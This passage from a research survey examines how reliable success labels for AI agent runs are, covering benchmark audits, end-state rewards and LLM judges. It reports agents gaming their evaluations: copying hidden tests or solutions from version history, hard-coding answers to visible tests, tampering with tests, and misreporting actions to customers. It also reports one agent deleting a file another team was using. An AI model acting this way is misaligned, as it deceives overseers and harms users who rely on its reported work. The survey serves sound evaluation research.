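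Monitoring blocked shortcuts and also raised clean passes by 20 points. The unmonitored model may have been able to solve many of these tasks without shortcuts, but training didn't favor doing so. It may also have lost some of that ability, since its clean pass rate dropped sharply late in training while its ordinary test results could still rise.

These results probably overstate the monitor's benefit somewhat. The same monitor reduced the reward during training and counted the hacked passes afterwards, so a pass that used a shortcut missing from its list would count as clean. It's also unclear how much the quality judge contributed. The paper's introduction attributes the improvement to both remedies, but the experiment only compares the model with and without the monitor.

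### An audit of 3,810 passing runs

A monitor that flags suspicious behaviour can't establish that the behaviour earned the pass. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, set a stricter standard. Working at the data company Scale AI, they audited 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks and called a run a violation only if the record contained direct evidence of three things:

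- **Mechanism:** the agent bypassed or manipulated the evaluation, or deliberately misrepresented its work.
- **Intent:** the agent knowingly chose to do this, unless the act was deceptive by its nature.
- **Grade relevance:** the act affected the grade or the submitted answer, or the agent meant it to.

On a benchmark for writing tests, one agent fetched the original test file from a public site, asked for the source "verbatim" and reproduced its expected values, which met all three conditions. Another agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file, when the requirements called for an existing one. Luo and colleagues classed that pass as unearned but not as a violation, because nothing suggested that the agent was trying to exploit the grader.

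A program first scanned each run for signs of an exploit, and then an LLM judge classified the run. A second judge looked for reasons to overturn the verdict, and another model settled any disagreement. This changed the verdict in 7.9% of cases. A pass counted as legitimate by default.

The largest changes between models were on SWE-Bench Pro. For each company, the table covers tasks that both older models passed, and the newest model's row includes only the ones it also passed.

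| Model | Matched tasks passed | Tasks with a violation | Violation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% | 15–38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% | 60–84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% | 4–25% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 2% | 1–7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% | 59–76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% | 0–4% |

Most of the recent fall in violations came from agents less often finding the solution in a project's version history. Across all five benchmarks, such violations dropped from 33 for Fable 5 to 7 for Fable 5.1, and from 84 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 1 for GPT-6 Astra.

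The audit can reverse the ranking from the tests. Fable 5 passed 52 of the 70 SWE-Bench Pro tasks in its sample, and Fable 5.1 passed 36. But the auditors found violations in 39 of Fable 5's passes and 4 of Fable 5.1's, which leaves Fable 5 with 13 passes and Fable 5.1 with 32.

An unearned pass gives a memory bank a wrong success label, whether or not the agent meant to cheat. Counting the unearned passes that were not violations makes the most difference for GPT-5.1 Codex, the oldest of the three models. Only 2% of its passes were violations, but 30% were unearned, compared with 70% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4% for GPT-6 Astra.

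### How far the comparison can be trusted

Luo and colleagues used existing runs, and the agents had not all worked under the same conditions. Some may have had access to the web or to later version history while others did not. Luo and colleagues therefore do not attribute the recent fall to better alignment.

A model's violation rate can vary widely between benchmarks. Fable 5 committed a violation on 73% of the matched SWE-Bench Pro tasks but on only 1.5% of those in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. Luo and colleagues also cite results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, showing that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 30.4% of its runs on one benchmark and 0.7% on another. This may be because o3 could see the scoring code only on the first. A violation rate measured in one environment may therefore not hold in another.

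Opus 4.7 also had three attempts per task, while Fable 5 had one. A task was counted as a violation if any passing attempt included a violation, so the extra attempts could only have raised Opus 4.7's rate of 24% and can't explain why Fable 5's rate was higher, at 73%.

A model that stops exploiting a task will often fail it, which removes the task from the comparison. Luo and colleagues checked for this effect by looking only at the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed. Fable 5 still committed violations on 24 of them (67%), so dropped tasks account for only about 7 percentage points of the fall.

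In a small human check, two of the researchers labelled 39 runs as legitimate, unearned or violation, and agreed on 31 of them. The automated verdicts matched all 31, but a system that is wrong 9% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing that. The eight runs on which the researchers disagreed were probably the hardest to judge, and they can't be used to measure the system's accuracy.

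Luo and colleagues also tried to close the loopholes in three tasks. In one, they blocked the recorded route to the solution, and the old exploit stopped working. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts found it. After they removed the copy, none of the later attempts reached the protected material. Checking a repair therefore requires fresh runs as well as repeating the known exploit.

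### Benchmarks designed to reveal exploits

An audit has to infer from a run whether the agent cheated. Some benchmarks make this easier by changing the task.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tasks in which no program can satisfy both the instructions and the tests. Luo and colleagues explain that any pass must therefore exploit the evaluation. Suppose the instructions ask for invoices with the oldest first, but the test expects the newest first. An agent can pass only by ignoring the instructions or tampering with the test. Because every success label on these tasks is false, the pass rate measures how often agents exploit the evaluation.

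This gives a clear measure, but the situation is unusual, and agents may behave differently when an honest solution exists. An agent might also sincerely decide that the test is right and the instructions contain a mistake, unless the prompt specifies which to follow.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used solvable tasks with two sets of tests. The agent can see and run tests of individual features. Hidden tests then combine those features in ways that the instructions already require. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

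$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

A complete program should have a gap close to zero. The 30 tasks range from a small program that reads data files to an operating system kernel. Agents usually passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely.

The most extreme exploit came from a task to build a compiler, which translates source code into instructions that a computer can run. The coding agent Codex instead produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same session was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the agent's attempts selected the table because it had the higher visible score. A memory bank that ranked runs by test score would also place the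 table above the real compiler.

But deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its parts didn't share the information a combined query needs. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, which seems too broad for failures like this. The gap is better understood as a measure of how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality, whatever the reason.

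The overstatement tends to grow with the size of the project. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length predicted the gap only roughly. Showing the agent more demanding tests did not reliably reduce the gap. It cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on one database task but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task.

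Hidden tests detect only incorrect programs, so they too can miss cheating, such as when an agent copies a correct solution. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests with an LLM judge and a check for edited test files, using programming problems in an environment where agents could easily hard-code answers or alter the tests. The LLM judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little. That may be because hard-coded answers are easy to spot in a short program, in which case the result might not hold for a project with thousands of lines. Codex and Claude Code, two widely used coding agents, both openly exploited the *EvilGenie* tasks.

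### Rates at the end of 2026

The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) currently covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) says the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The table also includes tracker figures that Faisal and the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported.

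| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers passing unit tests dishonestly, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Because the definition is this broad, Gray Swan's percentages can't be used to estimate how many passing patches are exploits.

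They do fit the pattern in the Scale AI audit, where the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models committed far fewer violations than their predecessors. Earlier in 2026, high rates were still easy to find among leading models. MIRI quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried an exploit in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a test called MirrorCode. These results are reasonable evidence that the two companies' newest models take fewer shortcuts. But only the Scale AI audit compares successive models on the same tasks, and differences in access may explain part of its result.

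Some exploits also go undetected. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures cheating with an LLM monitor and treats its rates as lower bounds for this reason. A model that hides its shortcuts better would appear to cheat less.

A lower cheating rate also does not mean that the tests have become harder to exploit. If a solution remains in a project's history, any model that looks for it can still use it. The Gray Swan table includes models that cheated in more than half of their runs, and an operator that switches to one of these to save money could see exploits return even if the tests stay the same.

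Success labels can also remain in use after the model that produced the runs is retired. If a company replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 but kept its memory bank, the new agent would learn from the old agent's runs. In the Scale AI sample, 39 of the 52 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Fable 5 passed involved a violation.

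## Environment rewards that check only the end state

Many agent tasks produce no code to test, so their success labels often come from an environment reward, which depends only on the final database or answer. The agent's reasoning and most of what it told the user don't affect the score.

### Comparing a database with the expected state

τ²-bench is a customer-service benchmark from Sierra, a company that builds such agents. It gives the agent a company's policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database, while an LLM plays the customer. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, list 50 airline tasks, which share a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.

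Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, describe one of these tasks. A customer named Sophia has seven reservations and suspects that some are duplicates. The agent should find the clashes and cancel two bookings. The benchmark scores the run in five steps:

1. The task comes with a reference sequence of tool calls, which here includes the two cancellations.
2. The grader applies these calls to the original database to get the expected final state.
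3. It compares that state with the database the agent left behind.
4. If the task lists facts that the customer must hear, such as a price, the grader searches the agent's messages for them.
5. The reward is 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise.

*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) calls this final-state evaluation. The agent can look up a reservation twice or cancel the bookings in the opposite order, and the final rows will be the same. But if it also cancels a third booking, the two states differ and the run fails.

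### Checking selected conditions

Each telecom task in τ²-bench comes with small functions, called assertions, that test whether a condition holds. The tasks don't require one particular final database. In one kind of task, the customer's phone has no service because it is in airplane mode. The agent has to guide the customer to the right setting, and the assertion tests whether the phone's service status is "connected".

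AppWorld applies the same idea to nine simulated everyday apps, including Gmail, Spotify and the payment app Venmo. The agent writes code to operate the apps. *ProST* (2025) explains that the benchmark then checks the final database against several hand-written assertions. For a task to repay a friend $20, the assertions might require one new payment, the right recipient and the right amount. The agent could find the friend's account through an email or the phone's contacts, and either route would pass.

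Comparing the whole database catches stray changes but can reject a good outcome that the task's author didn't foresee. Assertions can accept many good outcomes, but they catch only the errors that somebody wrote a check for.

### Matching an answer or a page

Many tasks in the WebArena web benchmark ask for information, so they leave no change to inspect. *WebChoreArena* (2025), which uses the same scoring rules, describes three ways of checking an answer. An exact match requires the same text as the reference answer. A "must include" check accepts any answer that contains the reference answer somewhere. A fuzzy match has an LLM decide whether the two mean the same thing, so this part of the environment reward is an LLM judge.

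For other tasks, the grader compares the final page's address with the expected one, or reads a particular page element to see whether a change took effect. *WebArena* (2023) justifies checking results on the grounds that comparing clicks with a reference sequence would ignore other valid ways to do the task.

### Confident wording and missing steps

If an agent tells Sophia it has cancelled both flights but never calls the cancellation tool, the database rows stay unchanged and the reward is 0. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, which announces the benchmark's next version, says success depends on whether the agent makes the correct database updates, however convincing the conversation sounds. This makes environment rewards a useful standard for catching false completion claims, and later studies use τ²-bench and AppWorld this way.

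The protection is weaker for tasks where the database should stay unchanged, because an agent can say almost anything without changing it. It is also weaker for string matching, which checks the agent's words.

An end-state check also doesn't show how the agent reached that state. For example, a customer-service agent is supposed to get explicit confirmation before processing a return, but the database looks the same if it doesn't. *CXBench* (2026) notes that τ-bench, the original version of Sierra's benchmark, acknowledges this case. An end-state check also can't detect when a correct answer came from an unreliable shortcut, such as the one for map distances discussed later.

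End-state checks can also miss side effects. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, checks only the parts of the computer's state that are relevant to the task. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent could take extra harmful actions without losing the reward. Testing a grader for such gaps requires another way to observe the side effects, so *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) makes independent access to them one of six requirements for its audit method.

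### Successes that broke the rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often runs that earned the τ-bench reward broke a rule along the way. They call such a run a corrupt success. They had three models attempt the airline and retail tasks four times each, and then had GPT-5 judge the runs. The judge received the company's policy, the task's reference information and the full transcript, and checked six things:

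- **Policy compliance:** the agent's actions followed the policy.
- **Policy faithfulness:** its statements about the policy were true.
- **Execution consistency:** its claims about what it had done matched its tool calls.
- **Data faithfulness:** it reported information from the tools accurately.
- **Intent adherence:** it respected the customer's stated preferences.
- **Question fulfilment:** it answered every direct question or explained why it couldn't.

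Each check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a violation. Multiplying them by the original reward $U$ gives a stricter one, $U'$:

$$U' = U \cdot I_{pc} \cdot I_{pf} \cdot I_{ec} \cdot I_{df} \cdot I_{intent} \cdot I_{qf}$$

A single violation therefore cancels the success. The last column of the table gives the share of reported successes that this removes.

| Agent | Tasks | Original success rate | Success without violations | Successes with a violation |
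|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the retail tasks, Mistral scores higher than Kimi under the original reward but lower under the stricter one. Consistency also drops under the stricter reward. GPT-5 earned the original reward in all four attempts on 58% of the retail tasks, but went all four attempts without a violation on only 24%.

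In one airline run, a customer asked to move a trip to the next day. Kimi booked the correct flights, so the database matched the expected end state and the reward was 1. But it had told the customer that the second flight left at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m., the time in the tool's output, which would have left the customer waiting at the airport for six hours.

In another, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5 looked up her account, which listed a regular membership, but then passed her to a human colleague with a note describing her as a Gold member. The grader required only that the agent look up the account and leave the database unchanged, so this run also earned full marks. The colleague might well have granted her benefits she wasn't entitled to.

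Storing runs like these in a memory bank is risky even though the task's final state is right. Kimi told one customer about a 48-hour free cancellation window that isn't in the policy. A system that draws lessons from successful conversations could store that invented rule and repeat it to other customers.

### How far the 27–78% depends on the judge

Cao and colleagues manually examined all 131 airline successes in which the judge had found a violation, and confirmed the violation in 124. Removing the other seven lowers the airline rates by only two to four percentage points, so false alarms can't explain most of the result.

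Missed violations are harder to rule out. The manual review covered only the runs the judge had flagged. The study's other checks, including one of 150 randomly chosen judgements, also started from errors the judge had reported. Nobody measured how many violations the unflagged runs contained.

This matters most for the comparison between models, because GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the agents, and it had the lowest rate of violations. If it tended to overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes, its rate would be too low, and the manual review wouldn't have revealed this.

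### How far it depends on what counts

The definition of a violation makes a larger difference. One of Kimi's runs counted as corrupt because the agent said that basic economy tickets can't be modified and left out an exception for cabin upgrades. The measure gives this error the same weight as cancelling a flight against the policy. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores severity and suggest weighting violations by risk.

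Their breakdown of the airline cases allows a narrower count, limited to violations of policy compliance, which concern the agent's conduct more than its statements. Across 50 tasks with four attempts each, GPT-5 had about 120 successes, Kimi 96 and Mistral 80. Policy compliance violations appeared in 13, 14 and 23 of those successes, or about 11%, 15% and 29%, compared with 27%, 38% and 78% for any violation. Even the narrower category includes some offers that the agent made but never carried out.

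Sharma and colleagues use a broader definition. Their tool, AgentPex, uses an LLM to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check runs against them. For the airline agent, it extracted 68 rules about output and 36 about the order of steps. The more rules there are, the more likely the agent is to break at least one in a long conversation.

AgentPex found several faults in the run where the agent correctly cancelled Sophia's two duplicate bookings. The agent had sent messages and tool calls at the same time, which the policy forbids. It had also said that her new itinerary "makes more sense", which broke a rule against subjective comments. AgentPex also flagged the agent for not looking up the bookings again to confirm the cancellations, a step that came from a plan an LLM had predicted for the task. The run scored 85 out of 100, but sorting runs only by whether they had any violations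 would put it in the same group as the run with the wrong departure time.

It therefore makes sense to choose a definition that suits the use. A false statement about refunds should keep a conversation out of a customer-service memory, but an overly friendly remark probably shouldn't. Cao and colleagues' results are good evidence that an end-state reward can miss serious violations in a substantial share of successes. The 78% figure applies to one model under a strict standard, and newer models may do better or worse.

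### Credit for doing nothing

Some τ-bench tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer asks to change a ticket that can't be changed under the policy, and the agent should look up the booking and refuse. If the task doesn't list anything the agent must tell the customer, the run passes as long as the database is unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that stopped immediately. It earned the reward on 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, passed 35% of the airline tasks. A second trivial agent, which put all the data it had into its reply, earned the reward on 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. Some tasks require only a short piece of text, such as "4", and a long enough reply is likely to contain it.

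An agent can benefit from this without cheating. If a faulty connection ended every run after the greeting, a memory system that relied on this reward would still store 38% of the airline runs as successes, and none of them would be useful as examples.

The telecom tasks avoid the problem because an idle agent fails them. Barres and colleagues generate each task by breaking something, such as switching on airplane mode, and check that the assertions don't all pass until every part of the reference solution is in place.

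WebArena has similar weaknesses. Its "must include" check ignores everything in the answer except the required text, and its LLM judge accepts an empty reply on tasks whose expected answer is "N/A". The judge can also accept wrong numbers. One task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes, but the judge accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53. Zhu and colleagues estimate that such problems inflate WebArena scores by 1.4 to 5.2%.

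More generally, a grader that relies on data the agent can read or write to may give full marks for tasks the agent hasn't solved. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) investigates this danger with BenchJack, a tool for auditing benchmarks.

### Wrong answer keys

A reward is also wrong if its reference solution is wrong. The *Benchmark* page for the τ-bench airline tasks on Princeton HAL, a leaderboard for AI agents, counts only 26 of the 50 tasks as clean. The other 24 have problems such as incorrect passenger details, ambiguous instructions, and dates in the past that make the request impossible.

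The worst answer keys contradict the policy. Some require the agent to cancel a flight that the policy forbids it to cancel, so the agent can earn the reward only by violating the policy. This may have contributed to the corrupt successes in the airline tasks.

*SABER* (2025) also found contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks, and retail tasks that tell the agent to charge "the credit card" of a customer who has several. The study produced a corrected version of the benchmark. Sierra later fixed incorrect expected actions in its own tasks, partly in response to outside audits.

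### Correct runs that get no credit

A full database comparison can penalize an agent for being helpful. Cao and colleagues describe a customer with a family emergency who wanted to cancel a ticket, then to change it, then to add insurance. The agent refused each request because the policy allowed none of them. It then offered a new booking, which the policy did allow, and the customer accepted.

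The simulated customer's acceptance message also contained the marker that ends the conversation, so the agent could not make the booking. The run earned the reward because the database stayed unchanged, which matched the expected state. If the agent had made the booking the customer wanted, the reward would have been 0.

Other graders break when something they depend on changes. Some of OSWorld's checks look for particular elements on live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that site changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section, which lowered a leading open-source agent's measured success rate on that section by 28 percentage points.

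In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) measured how many good runs a grader rejected. They tested GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks under four combinations of prompts and step limits, and human reviewers then checked every failed run. The reviewers compared the final state, screenshots and actions with the request, and didn't accept the agent's own account as sufficient evidence.

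| Set-up | Runs the grader accepted | Successes after human review | Share of successes the grader missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps, no guide | 49 | 58 | 16% |
| 15 steps, with a written guide | 49 | 61 | 20% |
| 25 steps, no guide | 43 | 57 | 25% |
| 25 steps, with a written guide | 51 | 63 | 19% |

Counting the missed successes raises the measured success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. The causes of these misses include correct answers in the wrong format, changes that the final check didn't detect, and runs that reached the right result but ended with an action the grader couldn't handle.

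These figures put the grader's sensitivity at about 75–84%. The true value may be lower, because Gan and colleagues reviewed only the runs the grader had marked as failures. Any wrong run the grader accepted still counts as a success in the table, so the audit gives no estimate of how often the grader accepts wrong runs.

### Repairing the graders

*WebArena Verified* is a corrected version of WebArena. Its developers reviewed all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions, repaired faulty checks and replaced the "must include" rule. The new grader converts the agent's answer and the reference answer to a standard form before comparing them, so monthly sales listed under "Jan", for example, now match a reference that uses "January". The changes reduced false negatives by about 11% for the one baseline agent the developers tested.

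The repairs also target false positives. In an example from ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation, an agent is supposed to retrieve data but only opens the page that contains it. The original grader checked the page address and accepted the run. In the new version, the agent must return a structured answer stating what kind of task it performed, whether it succeeded and what data it found. An agent that reports navigation on a retrieval task fails. A task with no solution has a specific error code instead of the catch-all "N/A".

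The new grader also uses a recording of the traffic between the browser and the website. To check a change to a web page, it looks for the request that made the change and the server's response. ServiceNow can therefore rescore old runs from the recording, without the original website. The owner of a memory bank could use the same approach to correct old labels whenever somebody improves the grader.

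But checking for a particular browser request adds an assumption about how the agent does the task. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes Baya, an agent that can act through a website's programming interface without clicking through its pages. When Baya creates a forum post this way, it doesn't send the expected browser request, so the repaired grader doesn't count the run as a success. For their own tests, Baya's developers kept the corrected task descriptions but went back to WebArena's original outcome checks for many tasks.

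Because graders are programs, people can also test them like programs. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) does this for a reward that combines a database comparison with a search for required text. The database comparison works in any language, but the text search can fail a correct reply if the agent words it differently or answers in another language. The tests include cases with a known correct verdict and 21 deliberately introduced faults. Before storing any labels, an operator could start by checking that the grader passes a reference solution and, if the task requires any work, fails a run that does nothing.

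## LLM judges reading an agent's run

Unit tests and environment rewards depend on a check that someone wrote for the specific task. An LLM judge doesn't need one, but most judges can't inspect the website or database after the run. They have to infer what happened from whatever part of the record is in their prompt.

### What the judge receives

Each step of a web run consists of the agent's reasoning, its action and a view of the page. The view may be a screenshot or an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the page's buttons, links and other contents. A long run can contain dozens of these views, so most judges get a selection or a summary.

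*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared three designs for an LLM judge. The AER judge reads the agent's reasoning and actions, plus the final page as a screenshot or a written caption. In the NNetNav design, an LLM first describes how the page changed at each step, then the judge rates the run from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as a success. The paper's own, simpler judge reads the steps and the final page and answers three questions at once: whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating itself.

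| What the judge sees | What it can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the final reply | Whether the reply answers the request | Anything the agent did before replying |
| The final screen | Whether the requested result is visible | Results that appeared earlier, and changes that don't show on the screen |
| The agent's actions and reasoning | Whether the agent took sensible steps | Steps that failed although the agent wrote that they had worked |
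| Screens from the whole run | Whether each step had the intended effect | Changes that no screen shows, and small details in shrunken images |
| The run, plus tools for inspecting the environment | The actual files, records or settings | Anything it doesn't look up |

Giving an LLM judge more material doesn't necessarily make it better. Lù and colleagues ran their judge on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with and without the final page. Without it, the judge had 74% sensitivity and 61% precision. Adding the page's accessibility tree raised sensitivity to 86% but barely changed precision, which implies that the judge also accepted about 13% more failed runs. A screenshot was the better addition because it raised sensitivity to 78% and cut the number of failed runs accepted by about 10%. With both, precision was lower than with the screenshot alone.

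### Expert labels for 1,302 web runs

Earlier researchers often compared judges with a benchmark's own grading rules, which make mistakes too. Lù and colleagues built the first benchmark that tests judges of web agents against expert labels. Six experts labelled 1,302 runs by four agents on five benchmarks. They could open the websites when the screenshots weren't clear. A second expert labelled some of the runs and agreed with the first on 89% of them.

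None of the 12 judges reached a precision of 70%, so more than 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed. The simple judge running on GPT-4o had the highest precision, at 69.8%, and a sensitivity of 83.1%. NNetNav, which relied on summaries, had a precision of 52.5%. The benchmarks' own rules were stricter than all the judges, with a precision of 83.8% and a sensitivity of 55.9%.

Precision varied widely between benchmarks. The GPT-4o judge's precision was 95% on WorkArena, a set of basic office tasks, but 63% on WorkArena++, which combines such tasks into longer ones. The agents succeeded on only 9–18% of the WorkArena++ tasks, so there were many more failures for the judge to mislabel as successes.

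These errors can make a weak agent look good. On WebArena, the experts found that an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL succeeded in 33% of its runs, but the GPT-4o judge accepted 53%. Even if the accepted runs included every real success, more than a third of them would be failures.

### A re-test with newer judges

In November 2026, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 18 newer judges on 292 of these runs, 32% of which had succeeded. Subramanian gave each judge the request; the page address, action and shortened reasoning for every step; and a shortened accessibility tree of the final page, but no screenshots.

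Four of the judges were ordinary generative models. The other 14 were decision models, which return a probability for a yes-or-no question without writing text. Their precision ranged from 59% to 88%. The table below shows the four generative judges and one small decision model, Kev-4B. A run counted as accepted if the judge put its probability of success at 50% or higher.

AUROC measures how well each judge's probabilities separated successful runs from failed ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, give the results for 1,000 runs with the same mix of successes and failures.

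| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | AUROC | Good runs accepted per 1,000 | Wrong runs accepted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 65.3% | 88.0% | 0.887 | 277 | 147 |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 77.3% | 63.0% | 0.907 | 199 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 0.918 | 205 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.3% | 54.3% | 0.933 | 171 | 21 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 0.874 | 110 | 14 |

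For Kev-4B, the calculation starts from the 315 runs in 1,000 that succeed. The judge accepts 88.0% of them, or 277. Because these make up only 65.3% of everything it accepts, the total and the number of wrong runs are:

$$\frac{277}{0.653} \approx 424, \qquad 424 - 277 = 147$$

A memory bank filled by Kev-4B would therefore contain about ten times as many wrong runs as one filled by Haiku 5.5, but also two and a half times as many good ones. A strict judge seems better for a bank that stores only successes, because a missed success only makes the bank smaller, while an agent may copy a stored failure. The exception is a kind of task on which the agent rarely succeeds. Haiku 5.5 rejected about two out of three good runs, so it could easily leave the bank with no example of such a task.

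How strict a judge is depends partly on the threshold its operator sets. When Subramanian raised Kev-4B's threshold until its precision roughly matched that of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, Kev-4B's sensitivity fell to 29%, less than half of GPT-5.6's. Kev-4B had scored well on a measure that combines precision and sensitivity only because the 50% threshold happened to suit it.

The best precision in this re-test is almost 20 points higher than the best in the original study, but better models explain only part of the increase. The most precise of the newer judges also accepted far fewer good runs. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the 292 runs are only part of the original collection and have a different mix of tasks.

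### Thirty judges on phone runs

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) report results that look much better. They collected 931 runs by four agents in 59 Android apps, and two to four people labelled each run. They combined six judging methods with five models to make 30 judges, whose accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%.

The methods differed mainly in what they showed the judge. One showed it only the last screen and a text description of that screen. Another broke the task into smaller goals and looked for each one in the screenshots, and a third relied almost entirely on text. The simplest method gave the judge up to 48 screenshots from the run and the agent's actions, but not its reasoning. None of the more elaborate methods was significantly more accurate on any model, and the simplest method had the highest accuracy of all, 90.9%, with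 Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

Showing the LLM judges more of the run helped up to a point. Giving them the default 48 screenshots instead of only the last one added 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model. But for the same total amount of image data, 192 tiny screenshots gave worse results than 12 or 48 larger ones.

The choice of model also affected which mistakes a judge made. Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of the five more elaborate methods had misjudged. With GPT-5-mini, the judges had rejected a good run in 30 of 48 such cases. With Qwen2.5-VL, they had accepted a failed run in 71 of 78.

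Judges with the same accuracy can differ in this way. On runs from one of the phone benchmarks, judges based on GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL were both 88.8% accurate, but the first had a precision of 94% and the second 80%. When the researchers trained a small phone agent with each judge's verdicts as its reward, the one trained with the more precise judge did slightly better on easy tasks, at 42.6% against 39.9%. They call this result only suggestive, because it compares the best version from each training run, and the final versions tied on the full set of tasks.

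A judge that ranks agents well may not be good at selecting runs for a memory bank. Across the 30 judges, those with higher accuracy ranked the agents more faithfully, but precision was unrelated to ranking quality. A judge can accept many failed runs and still rank the agents correctly if it accepts failed runs at a similar rate for every agent.

### How 91% and 65% can both be right

The phone study reports accuracy, while the web studies emphasise precision. The web results also look respectable when measured by accuracy. In the re-test, Kev-4B judged 82% of the runs correctly, but a third of the runs it accepted had failed. A judge that rejected every run would have been right 68% of the time.

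People also judged more of the phone runs successful, 53% against 32% in the web re-test. The best phone judge accepted 96% of the successful runs and about 15% of the failed ones, so its precision was 88%. With the same error rates, its precision would be 74% if 32% of runs succeeded, as in the web re-test, and 41% if only 10% did. The rate at which it accepted failed runs was five times that of Opus 5.5 in the web re-test.

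Many phone tasks also have results that a judge can see. Judges reached 81–86% accuracy from the last screenshot alone. A screenshot may show that an alarm is set for seven o'clock, but not whether a script changed the right rows in a large database.

A judge's accuracy also depends on which runs it has to tell apart. Success rates in the phone study ranged from 14% to 89%, depending on the agent and benchmark. If the weakest agents often fail in obvious ways, a judge can be accurate overall without being able to spot subtle errors.

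*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes obvious cues less useful to a judge. For file and database tasks, it keeps at most three successful and three failed runs of each task. Failed runs are usually longer, so for office software it includes long successes and short failures to prevent a judge from going by length. Thirteen models that could only read the runs had average F1 scores between 54% and 75%.

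An error rate measured on one collection may therefore be wrong for another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues mathematically that a judge's error rates can't in general carry over from one agent to another, because they can depend on the runs it reads. In the phone study, a judge that other researchers had trained on web runs was only 76% accurate on phone runs, worse than all 30 of the study's own judges.

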